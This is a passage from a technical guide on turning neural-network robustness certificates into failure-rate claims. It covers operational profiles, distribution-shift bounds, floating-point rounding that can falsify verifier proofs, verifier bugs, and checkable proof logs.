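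Published certified accuracy is not enough to calculate accuracy among accepted inputs, because it leaves out mislabelled inputs that have certificates. For LipNeXt, accuracy among accepted inputs could be anywhere from 91.8% to 100% without an attack. The lower end is slightly below the network's ordinary accuracy because the check might reject only inputs that the network labels correctly. An assessor should therefore also ask how many mislabelled test inputs pass the check.

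In practice, certification seems to filter out many mistakes. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) tested four small networks on ten kinds of traffic sign. Rejecting images that could not be certified at a modest radius removed about 75% of the misclassified images and about 11% of the correctly classified ones. In their rounded example, correct answers fall from 90% to 80% of all images and wrong answers from 8% to 2%, so accuracy among accepted images rises from about 92% to 98%. This supports the idea Liu, Miné and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Local Robustness Verification*, that an input's robustness can help decide whether to trust the network's prediction for it.

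A radius that filters out mistakes well may be too small to cover realistic attacks. For one network, Franco and colleagues found that at a radius of about 0.003 in the maximum norm, about 75% of images were classified correctly and certified, and only 1% were misclassified and certified. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that radius is less than a single brightness step of 1/255. An operator who raises the radius to cover realistic attacks will also reject more correct answers.

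The filter also works poorly on inputs unlike the training data. Franco and colleagues prove that networks built from linear layers and ReLUs are robust at inputs far enough from that data, so a picture that belongs to none of the classes can receive a certificate. In their experiments, standard detection methods identified such inputs better than verification did.

An operator can monitor the abstention rate during use without labels. A sudden rise may indicate an attack or a change in the inputs. Detecting a fall in accuracy among accepted inputs requires people to label a fresh random sample of them.

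## From robustness to failure rates in deployed use

An operator usually wants to know a classifier's failure rate in ordinary use, which is the probability that it will mislabel the next input. This rate depends on the probability distribution of the inputs that the deployed system receives, called the operational distribution or, in software engineering, the operational profile. Converting certified accuracy into a failure rate requires further evidence.

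### What the 5% and the 22% measure

In the running example, the classifier mislabels 50 of the 1,000 test inputs, or 5%. It labels another 170 correctly but without a certificate, so 22% are mislabelled or uncertified. The 5% estimates the failure rate when inputs resemble the test set and nothing disturbs them. The 22% is an upper limit on the failure rate when an attacker changes every input in the most harmful way the radius allows. Both figures need an allowance for sampling error.

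In ordinary use, rain, dirt and vibration alter images in ways that nobody chose to cause errors, so a change within the radius seldom does as much harm as it could. But many ordinary changes go far outside the radius. If the sun comes out, every pixel may brighten by more than the radius, and the certificate no longer applies. Suppose 10% of inputs undergo a change larger than the radius. All of them could fail, including the certified ones, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 22% to 32%.

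*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) links worst-case robustness to security, and the probability of failure under random changes to safety and reliability. A network that is better on one measure can be worse on the other. Of De Palma's two CIFAR-10 networks, the one with many certificates mislabels 18.4% of unaltered images, and the one with almost none mislabels 11.8%. The second network would fail less often if there were no attacker and the images were like those in the test set.

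### How often a random change causes a failure

The two-pixel classifier is not locally robust at (0.8, 0.5) with a radius of 0.25 in the maximum norm, because it assigns label B to one corner of the square of inputs within that radius. That corner is a triangle covering only 2% of the square, so if all changes within the radius are equally likely, 98% of them do not change the label.

In the running example, the same calculation can give a much lower failure rate under random changes than under attack. Suppose that a random change within the radius alters the label 2% of the time at each of the 170 correct but uncertified inputs, and that the 50 mislabelled inputs stay wrong. The 780 certified inputs cannot fail, so the failure rate is (50 + 3.4)/1,000, or 5.3%, compared with at most 22% under attack.

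For a neural network, the failing part of a ball may be far smaller than 2%, and simple random sampling may never hit it. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate such small probabilities by splitting them into a series of larger ones:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs from the ball and measure how close each comes to a change of label.
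2. Keep the closest tenth, and record how close an input had to be to stay in.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy about at random, rejecting any move that takes it further from a change of label than the recorded limit.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the inputs have a different label.

Each round of selection contributes a factor of 0.1. If there are five rounds and 40% of the final inputs have a different label, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.4, or 4 in a million.

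Webb and colleagues tested this on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the properties could fail. The splitting method found a counterexample for all 172, typically in about 3 seconds. Simple sampling took about 3 minutes per property and missed 8 of them, even with 10 billion samples. The splitting method also works on networks too large for exact verification, such as one with about two million parameters.

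A counterexample found this way is conclusive, but a search that finds none gives only a statistical estimate. Webb and colleagues warn that their method may be unsuitable where there is an effective adversary, who needs only one counterexample, however rare. The estimate also depends on which changes the assessor considers likely. Uniform noise in a ball is easy to sample, but it may differ greatly from the changes that occur in use, such as rain on a lens.

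### Adding up the input space cell by cell

A failure probability around one input says nothing about how often the system meets inputs of that kind. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine the two pieces of information. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate

failure rate = v₁λ₁ + v₂λ₂ + … + vₘλₘ.

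Here vᵢ is the visiting rate of cell i, the probability that the next input falls into it, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input from that cell.

A space with three cells is enough to see how this works:

| Cell | Visiting rate | Evidence | Failure rate in the cell | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | A proof covers the whole cell | 0% | 0% |
| B | 25% | A proof covers 96% of the cell | At most 4% | At most 1.0% |
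| C | 5% | 300 of 1,000 random inputs mislabelled | About 30% | About 1.5% |

The failure rate is about 2.5%. Cell C accounts for more than half of it, although the system rarely operates there. A simple average over the three cells would give 11.3%.

Formal proof can set or bound λ, the failure rate of an individual cell. A proof that the classifier returns the true label throughout cell A sets λ to zero with no sampling error. A partial proof, as in cell B, limits λ to at most the share of the cell it leaves uncovered. (Zhao and colleagues write that λ can be set to the share the proof does cover, which must be a slip.) The visiting rates always come from data, and so do the failure rates of cells that the verifier cannot handle.

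The result depends heavily on four assumptions:

- **Each cell has one true label.** If a fifth of cell A really belongs to another class, the proof guarantees that the classifier is wrong there. If inputs are spread evenly over the cell, this adds 14 percentage points to the failure rate.
- **The visiting rates are right.** If the system visits cell C 10% of the time and cell A 65%, the failure rate rises from 2.5% to 4.0%, with no change in the classifier.
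- **Inputs are spread evenly within a cell.** If all the inputs in cell B fall into the 4% without a proof, every one of them could fail, and the total could reach 26.5%. Cell A doesn't need this assumption for its proof, because the proof covers the whole cell.
- **The cells are the right size.** Smaller cells make a single true label more plausible, but they also leave fewer recorded inputs in each cell from which to estimate its visiting rate.

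### Results on points in a square

Zhao and colleagues tried the model on a data set from Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a unit square. The closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so they divided the square into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide. They estimated the visiting rates by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability on every recorded point and adds the bumps up. They then sampled points in each cell and counted the wrong labels.

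| Data set | Test error | Simple average over cells | Cell model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

For the three sets of points, Zhao and colleagues take the low cell averages as a sign that the classifiers are robust, but the averages could also reflect a problem with the data or the model. The model assumes that the recorded data come from the operational distribution. If the test points do too, the test error and the cell model estimate the same quantity, and they shouldn't differ by a factor of almost four, let alone ten.

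One likely cause is the treatment of empty cells, which have no recorded point to supply a true label. Zhao and colleagues give each empty cell the label the classifier returns most often there, so if the classifier gets the cell completely wrong, the model counts it as completely right. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier does very badly in some regions. This explanation fits the fact that the gap is smallest for the dense data, where fewer cells should be empty. The smooth bumps may add to the problem in the Siemens data. They are 0.2 wide, or 50 cells, so they spread probability away from the crowded middle of the square, where most of the errors occur.

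The stated uncertainty also needs checking. The 97.5% upper confidence bound is the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations. For the Siemens points, the reported variance of 0.000004 implies a standard deviation of 0.002 and a bound of about 0.88%. The paper gives 0.49%, which matches only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation itself. An assessor would have to resolve this discrepancy before using the bound, which in any case does not account for wrong labels in empty cells.

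### Too many cells for images

Dividing the range of each of the 784 brightness values in an MNIST image into just two intervals produces about 10²³⁶ cells. Zhao and colleagues suggest evaluating only the most visited cells, for instance those that account for 99% of visits, and assuming that the classifier always fails in the rest. This is safe if the visiting rates are right, but in this example it adds one percentage point to the estimated failure rate, which rules out any claim of 1 failure in 10,000.

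The image experiments used a second neural network to compress each image into a few numbers, 8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimated the visiting rates in that smaller space. They then measured how often random changes around images from the most visited cells led to a wrong label. The size of these changes was based on the distance between classes, not on measured camera noise. The later version, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), lets every value of a CIFAR-10 image change by up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps. Few cameras are that noisy, so a figure like the 23.4% in the table probably reflects heavy noise more than ordinary use.

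Dong and colleagues also changed how they combine the results. They draw recorded images at random, estimate the failure probability around each, and average these estimates, weighted by how common each kind of image is. But if the images were recorded in operation, common kinds are already drawn more often, so weighting by frequency seems to count it twice. An unweighted average would then be the better estimate.

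Experiments by Dong and colleagues show why a failure rate must account for both accuracy and robustness. Adversarial training raised the test error on CIFAR-10 from 8.5% to 16.3%, but lowered the estimated failure rate because the network became more robust to noise. For a ground robot that recognises traffic signs, adversarial training cut a standard detection score from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that a loss this large can make the system less reliable overall.

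Zhao's survey lists 15 estimators of robustness under random changes. Ten of them measure the failure probability around single inputs, and only the cell model uses an operational profile, which describes where the system will operate. Zhao considers it an open research question how to move rigorously from such estimates to claims about a whole system.

### Keeping only the regions with enough evidence

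If most of the input space contains no data, an operator can refuse to answer there. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that uncertainty about the environment makes an absolute guarantee against failure infeasible in practice. They propose a statistical guarantee that the error probability over the operational distribution is below a stated limit, with a stated confidence. Because they doubt that a network can achieve this alone, they add a monitor that checks every input during operation.

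The monitor groups recorded inputs by the network's internal values and draws a box around each group. It accepts a decision if the new input falls into a box where past decisions were good, and rejects it if the box contains bad ones. The guarantee consists of a limit on the error within each box and an estimate of how often future inputs fall into the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two for future work.

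An assessor can use a simple Bonferroni correction to bound the error in every box at once. Suppose there are 100 boxes, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that the error is below 1% in all of them. The bound for each box can then have at most a 0.05/100 chance of being wrong, which requires about 760 correctly labelled inputs per box without a failure, or 76,000 in total. These must be fresh inputs, because the monitor drew its boxes around the old ones. For a single 1% limit on the error over all accepted inputs, about 300 such inputs would be enough.

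The extra data protect against changes in how often the system visits each box. If the error is below 1% in every box, it is below 1% for accepted inputs whatever the visiting rates, provided the inputs within each box still follow the same distribution as before.

### When operation differs from the test sample

An assessor who has no such limits for separate regions can instead use the total variation distance, Λ, between the sampled and operational distributions. This is the largest difference in the probability of any one event under the two distributions. The probability that an input is correctly classified and certified can therefore differ by at most Λ between them. With Λ = 0.05, the lower bound of 75.7% on population certified accuracy falls to 70.7%.

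A distance of 0.05 could arise if 5% of the inputs came from a new source, such as a camera used at night. Even if every night picture failed, the other 95% would pass at the old rate, so the overall pass rate would be at least 71.9%. The general bound is lower because it also covers the worse case in which the new inputs replace only inputs that would have passed.

Five points may be tolerable for a claim of 75.7%, but the same shift ruins a claim about rare failures. A failure rate below 1 in 10,000 becomes one below 5.01%. Blohm and colleagues have to allow for shift twice, because their guarantee concerns only predictions above a confidence threshold. The probability of an exception, η, can rise by Λ, while the share of inputs that reach the threshold, p, can fall by Λ. The limit on exceptions among confident inputs therefore rises from η/p to

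(η + Λ)/(p − Λ).

With η = 0.0001, the limit is:

| Shift Λ | 1% of inputs reach the threshold | 50% reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 0.0001 | 2% | 0.04% |
| 0.001 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 0.005 | Over 100% | 1% |
| 0.05 | No limit | 11% |

If few inputs reach a threshold, a shift of half a percentage point removes the guarantee, so an assessor who expects any shift should choose a threshold that many inputs reach.

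### Small changes to every image

Total variation does not measure how far an input has moved. If a new camera makes every image slightly brighter, the old and new distributions may have no image in common. Λ is then 1 and the bound is zero, although the classifier may work as well as before. The Wasserstein distance, w, is more useful here. If we pair every input from one distribution with an input from the other, w is the smallest average distance between partners that any pairing can achieve.

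Ordinary certificates already give some protection against such a shift. If images move by w on average, the share that moves further than the radius ε is at most w/ε. If the certificates in the running example have a Euclidean radius of 0.5 and w is 0.1, at most 20% of inputs move further than the radius. Accuracy after the shift is therefore at least 75.7 − 20 = 55.7%, provided the true labels stay the same.

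Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, obtain a better bound for a classifier that adds random noise to each input and then runs the network once. Two inputs that lie a distance d apart produce overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so the probability of a correct answer can differ between them by at most

ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This limit grows more and more slowly as d increases. Its average over all pairs is therefore no larger than its value at the average distance, and the accuracy of the whole system can fall by at most ψ(w). With σ = 0.5 and w = 0.1, that is 8 percentage points, so an accuracy of 80% stays above 72%.

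The bound also covers an attacker whose changes are limited only on average. Such an attacker can leave alone the images that are hard to attack and concentrate the changes on vulnerable ones, whereas an ordinary certificate assumes the same limit for every image. However, the bound applies only to overall accuracy, not to individual predictions. Kumar and colleagues needed only about 25 seconds to compute it from 100,000 samples, and it holds for the whole distribution with 99.9% confidence.

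In pixel terms, though, the permitted shifts are tiny. Brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 image by one step shifts the image by 0.22 and lowers the bound by 17 points. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by measuring distance in the settings of a known transformation. For colour shifts, they multiply each colour channel by a power of two and add the noise to the exponents. With σ = 0.5 on this scale, a shift of 0.1 again lowers the bound by 8 points, but it now corresponds to a 7% change in the intensity of one channel. They certified 87.1% accuracy for colour shifts of any size by showing the network only one randomly chosen channel.

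The bound is useful only if the shift fits the chosen transformation exactly. If the new camera also blurs the picture, the distance in colour settings is infinite and the bound is useless. The distance is also infinite if the class proportions change, because Kumar and colleagues do not allow pairs with different labels. Total variation can still give a useful bound in that case. If the share of stop signs rises from 5% to 6%, the bound on the loss in accuracy can be as little as one point. For the noisy classifier, an assessor can add the bounds for the two kinds of shift. If 5% of the inputs come from a new source and the rest move by 0.1 on average, accuracy falls by at most 5 + 8 = 13 points.

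### Estimating the shift from operating data

All these bounds assume the distance is known, and measuring it is usually the hardest part. An assessor can show that a shift is large by training a program to tell old images from new ones. If the program correctly identifies 60% of a balanced set of fresh images, Λ is at least 0.2, because the best possible success rate is (1 + Λ)/2. But the guarantee requires an upper limit on Λ. A program's failure to tell the images apart doesn't provide one, because a better program might succeed.

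The Wasserstein distance is no easier to estimate from two separate collections of photographs. Unrelated images lie so far apart that even the best pairing would probably give a distance far above 0.1, even if nothing had changed between the collections. The assessor needs matched images, such as pictures of the same scenes taken with the old and new cameras. Any valid pairing gives an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance, so the assessor can use the average difference between matched pictures, plus an allowance for sampling error, as an upper estimate. This works for a planned change of equipment but not for a change in weather from one year to the next, because the assessor can't photograph last year's scenes in the new weather.

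Sometimes only the frequency of known conditions changes, and an operator can measure that without labelling the images. Suppose that 80% of the test inputs came from daytime and 20% from night, with certified accuracies of 80% and 70%, for an average of 78%. If inputs in the operating log are 75% day and 25% night, Λ is 0.05 and the general bound allows certified accuracy to fall by five points. Recalculating the average with the new proportions gives 77.5%, a fall of half a point. This calculation uses the cell model with two large cells, and it assumes that the daytime and night images each have the same distribution as in the test set.

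The mix of tasks can matter much more. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that a language model scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of the tasks in use resemble the easier test, the average is 87%, and if half of them do, it is 73%. The paper's mixes were illustrative, because nobody had measured how people used the model. Operating records often leave this uncertain, since important kinds of task may be rare in them and users report only some failures. Any stated failure probability should therefore come with the distribution it assumes. *ProCerDCL* (2026) is a method for checking compiled networks by sampling. Each verdict applies to one named distribution, and getting a verdict for another requires changing only the sampler.

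Dong and colleagues suggest updating the estimated visiting rates from incoming data and testing for sudden changes. This can alert the operator that an old claim no longer applies, but only after some of the new inputs have arrived.

### Counting failures in operation

An assessor can avoid these distances most directly by labeling a random sample of the inputs that the deployed system receives. The binomial bound then applies to the system's operation during the sampling period. Running the verifier on the same sample also gives a new certified accuracy. A claim about later use still assumes that conditions stay the same.

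The labels can be hard to obtain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether a vehicle should brake. If the monitor lets the vehicle continue, later recordings may show whether that was safe. If it brakes, the recordings can't show what would have happened otherwise, so the assessor has to simulate it. Successive decisions also depend on each other, so treating them as independent draws is at best an approximation.

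The kind of failure also matters. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers, so the rate of missed dangers is below about 0.013% with 95% confidence. If the log recorded only four failures of unknown kind, an assessor could assume that all four were missed dangers and report a higher limit of 0.018%. But in Bayesian assessments, which combine the log with earlier evidence about the software, they found that such cautious assumptions can still produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. It is therefore worth recording the type of every failure from the start.

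A classifier failure does not always cause a system failure. Dong and colleagues study an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. They use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to trace how a misclassified object could lead the vehicle too close to the equipment. Suppose the classifier misses an obstacle 2.5% of the time and a sonar check misses it 1% of the time. If the two fail independently, both miss it in 0.025% of cases. If both tend to miss obstacles in the same cluttered scenes, the rate could be as high as 1%, so the assessor needs evidence about joint failures before multiplying the two figures.

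## Whether the proof holds for the software that runs

All the bounds so far start from a count of certificates, so they fail if the certificates are false. A certificate can be false because the verifier has a bug, or because the deployed program computes a slightly different function from the one the verifier analysed.

Most verifiers analyse a network that computes with real numbers, which have unlimited precision, while the deployed network rounds at almost every step. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that almost none of the tools in the annual verification competition account for this rounding. Some, such as PyRAT, control the rounding in their own calculations, but their proofs still describe the real-number network.

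### How the order of a sum can change the label

Many networks compute in single precision, a 32-bit format that keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It can store 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, but the next number it can store is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use sums of this kind to show that a result can depend on the order of the operations:

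(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Suppose this sum is the score for label A, and label B scores 0.5. With real numbers, A wins by 0.5, and a verifier can prove it. But the deployed network returns B if it adds from left to right, and A if it cancels the large numbers first.

Scores in real networks are much smaller, and so are the rounding errors. Neighbouring single-precision numbers near 10 are about a millionth apart. Rounding can change the label only where its lead over the next-highest score is as small as the error accumulated across the layers.

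Developers often don't control the order in which numbers are added. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and may combine them differently from one run to the next. Manino and colleagues show that rounding can even make a function's computed value fall when its exact value doesn't. The function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of the ReLU, never decreases as x grows, but in single precision it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

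### Attacks that exploit rounding

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) demonstrated that two verifiers produced false proofs of robustness for images with adjusted brightness. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found false proofs for unmodified test images. They moved each image toward the decision boundary until its predicted label changed, then tested whether a verifier would certify the original image as robust at exactly that distance, which a sound verifier would never do.

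β-CROWN, one of the methods inside α,β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 MNIST images (2.6%) for a very small network. An exact optimisation solver wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 (15.8%) for a network with 100 neurons per hidden layer. The solver's own numerical tolerances may explain part of its higher rate. Attacks on randomized smoothing succeeded for up to 21% of images. The smoothing theorem allows any base classifier, including one that rounds, but the calculations of the noise and the radius also involve rounding.

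Jin and colleagues chose each radius to lie at the boundary, so these rates are much higher than an assessor should expect for a radius fixed in advance. With a fixed radius, only images whose boundary lies almost exactly at that radius are at risk. For LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy falls by 13.1 points between 36/255 and 72/255, or about 0.36 points per brightness step. At that rate, a rounding shift of a thousandth of a step in the radius would affect about 4 images in a million.

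The attacks also accepted a change if its computed size was within the radius, although its true size could be slightly larger. For linear classifiers on MNIST, the highest success rate was 23.24% under this test and 0.16% when the true size had to be within the radius.

Subtracting a small safety margin from every certified radius does not reliably correct for rounding error, because the size of the error depends on the network and the data. Jin and colleagues note that for some linear classifiers, an attack works even after subtracting 0.1 from the radius.

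Rounding is a more serious problem when the assessor doesn't trust whoever supplied the network. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect details of how a computer runs them, such as the order of additions, and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested gave wrong bounds for these networks. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because that only makes the bounds more precise for a network computed with real numbers, and the software that runs rounds its results.

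A common way to guard against rounding error is to calculate with intervals and round their ends outward. In the sum above, adding from left to right gives the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both possible results. But if the verifier cancels the large numbers first, it gets exactly 1, which excludes the 0 that the deployed network computes. Interval bounds are therefore sound for the deployed network only if they account for the order in which it adds. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when this order can vary from run to run, although some developers claim otherwise.

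### Different results on different computers

The 2025 competition showed the effect on ordinary verification problems. The table compares the two sets of results that Kaulen and colleagues published for the regular track, without and with a tolerance for rounding:

| Verifier | Marked wrong, no tolerance | Marked wrong, with tolerance | Accepted proofs, no tolerance | Accepted proofs, with tolerance |
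|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |

For every tool, the number of results marked wrong rises by exactly as much as the number of accepted proofs falls. The tolerance affects at most 2.5% of each tool's proofs, except for SobolBox, which relies on sampling. An assessor can't settle these cases by asking which verifier is right, because the answer may depend on the computer that runs the network.

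In principle, a tool that checks the program code could account for exactly how that code does arithmetic. The tools that Manino and colleagues tested are not ready for this, because they gave wrong verdicts roughly one time in five and could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, also does not specify enough detail to determine how the deployed code will round.

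### Bugs that produce false proofs

A bug in the verifier can do far more damage than rounding. Troxell and colleagues found one in 2026 by testing a popular verifier on networks they knew were not robust. To prove that a label cannot change, a verifier has to rule out every other label. One of this verifier's routines checked the other labels in turn but returned only the last result. If an attacker could turn "car" into "truck" but not into "stop sign", and "stop sign" came last, the verifier reported a proof. The developers have since fixed the bug.

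Comparing verifiers may not reveal such a bug, because the competition's organisers treat an input as robust if no tool finds a counterexample. Troxell and colleagues could see the mistake because they had separately calculated the exact distance to the boundary and set the radius beyond it.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports several faults in the certifier published with *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. One made the certifier compute Lipschitz constants that were far too small when a layer had very small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged. The certifier then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius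 succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images despite their certificates, so true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%.

Another fault let an input be certified at any radius if all labels had the same score. Such an input lies on the decision boundary, so its true radius is zero.

### Why tool errors do not average out

If randomized smoothing draws fresh noise for every input, its false certificates occur independently. Their share of a large test set will then be close to its expected value, so subtracting α from the certified accuracy accounts for them.

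A bug can make most of the certificates false at once, and testing more inputs only repeats the mistake. For the MNIST network above, 9,842 of 10,000 inputs passed, and the exact binomial bound correctly puts the population pass rate at 98.2% or more with 95% confidence, but those passes do not show that the network is robust.

The stated confidence level accounts only for sampling error. If that level is 95% and the assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that a bug has invalidated the certificates, the overall confidence is about 93%, and testing more inputs cannot raise it above 98%.

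Attacking the certified inputs is a simple check for large errors. One successful attack within the certified radius shows that something is wrong with the verifier, the settings or the deployed program. If the attack fails on 300 randomly chosen certificates, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that it would succeed on fewer than about 1% of all the certificates. The attack would have exposed the fault in the MNIST example immediately, but it can miss false certificates at inputs that are hard to attack. Testing the verifier on problems with known answers, including some where the network is not robust, helps to find those errors, as does using a second verifier that shares little code with the first.

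### A certifier with verified code

Tobler and colleagues rewrote the Lipschitz certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a written specification. The specification requires every certified output to be robust, and Dafny checks a proof that the code meets it. This rules out the faults described above, provided that the specification, the mathematical facts assumed in the proof, and Dafny itself are correct.

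They also had to replace the method for calculating Lipschitz constants. The original method approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a certified radius that is too large. For the two-pixel classifier, whose constant is 5, stopping at 4.9 would give a radius of 1.4/4.9 = 0.286, just beyond the boundary at 0.28. The new method approaches the value from above, so stopping early only makes the radius smaller.

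On the same networks, verified code reduced certified accuracy by 0.01 percentage points for MNIST, 0.03 for Fashion MNIST (a set of clothing pictures) and 0.22 for CIFAR-10. Certifying an output took about 8 milliseconds. Calculating the constants beforehand took 20 minutes for Fashion MNIST and several hours for CIFAR-10.

The restriction to simple networks lowers certified accuracy much more. The certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without constant terms. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 35.95% at a radius of 0.141, while the best unverified result at that radius was 78.1% at the time.

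### Certificates that allow for rounding

The proof in Dafny still assumes that the network computes with real numbers. Murray searched near test images and found inputs that the verified certifier approved even though, because of rounding, a change within the radius could alter their label. The radii were far too small to matter in practice in single precision, but some were large enough to matter in 16-bit formats.

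Murray's solution is to require a larger lead before issuing a certificate. For each rival label, the condition is

m(x) − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

Here m(x) is the computed lead over the rival, and L bounds how fast the lead can change as the input moves. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at x, and E₂ bounds that error anywhere in the ball. Murray calculates these bounds layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error it receives by at most a known factor and also adds new error.

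The new error grows with the product of the number of terms in each sum and the format's relative rounding error. Each sum in the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 terms, so the product is about 0.0002 in single precision. In the 16-bit format float16 it is about 1.5, which is too large for the method to work.

To reduce the loss, an assessor can also run the network in double precision and measure most of the rounding error at x directly. E₂ still needs the worst-case limit, because nobody can measure the error at every input in the ball. The table shows the results in single precision, before and after allowing for rounding:

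| Data set | Radius | Share certified, worst-case limits | Certified accuracy, error at x measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% → 95.50% | 95.40% → 95.27% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% → 82.16% | 79.54% → 78.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% → 18.90% | 35.95% → 25.57% |

The first pair of figures includes mislabelled inputs that have certificates. With precomputed constants, the worst-case check takes about a millisecond per image. It rejected all the false certificates that Murray constructed to test it, but in float16 it could not certify any ordinary test images.

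For MNIST and Fashion MNIST, extending the certificate to cover rounding lowers certified accuracy only slightly. The large loss on CIFAR-10 probably reflects loose error limits more than real failures, since measuring the error at x recovers much of the loss. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, certified 47% of a sample of 100 CIFAR-10 images, but it covered a smaller set of changes and took tens of seconds per image.

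A proof assistant has checked Murray's theorems, but not the Python program that applies them, so the program could still have bugs. The theory also assumes standard rounding rules, which some hardware and optimised code may not follow.

### Proofs that a second program can check

An assessor can have the verifier output each proof for a separate program to check, instead of verifying the verifier itself. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are too complex to verify directly, but a checker can be small enough to verify.

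For the earlier one-input network with score 1.5 − max(0, t) − max(0, −t), the verifier records that the two ReLUs lie on or below the lines (t + 1)/2 and (1 − t)/2. The checker confirms both inequalities, adds them, and finds that the score is at least 0.5. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the lines. If the verifier split the problem into cases, the checker also confirms that the cases cover the whole ball and checks the proof for each one. A proof that ruled out only the last rival label would fail this check.

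According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), checking a verifier's proof consists mainly of walking through the cases and adding up linear expressions. If rounding has misled the verifier, the check fails and the user gets a warning. The network may still be robust at that input even though the recorded proof is flawed, so an assessor should count the input as inconclusive.

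The checker can also have bugs or rounding errors. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a checker that uses exact arithmetic and is written in a system that can verify its code. It is slower than the original checker, and its code had not yet been fully verified.

Proof logs leave certified accuracy unchanged if every proof passes the check, but they need time and storage. The number of cases in a proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that even small networks may need a lot of memory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method for removing steps the conclusion does not need. The best version of the method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20%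 to verification time.

Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. For now, an assessor can require proofs for small networks and rely on attacks and a second verifier for larger ones. A checked proof that assumes real-number arithmetic still needs an allowance for rounding.

### Compressing or recompiling the network afterwards

Developers often compress a network before deployment, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. The compressed network is a different function, so the original network's certificates don't automatically apply to it.

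Suppose compression changes the two-pixel classifier's score from 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1 to 2.5x₁ − 4.5x₂ + 1. At (0.8, 0.5), the score falls from 1.4 to 0.75. The label is still A, so an ordinary accuracy test shows no difference. But the distance to the boundary in the maximum norm falls from 0.2 to 0.107, so a certificate at a radius of 0.15 is now false.

Some certificates still hold after compression. At a radius of 0.05, the original score is at least 1.05 throughout the square. Compression lowers the score by (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is at most 0.70 there, so the compressed score stays positive. An assessor can transfer a certificate to the compressed network if the proven margin is larger than the greatest change in score that compression can cause within the ball. Otherwise, the compressed network needs new proofs from a verifier that supports its number format.

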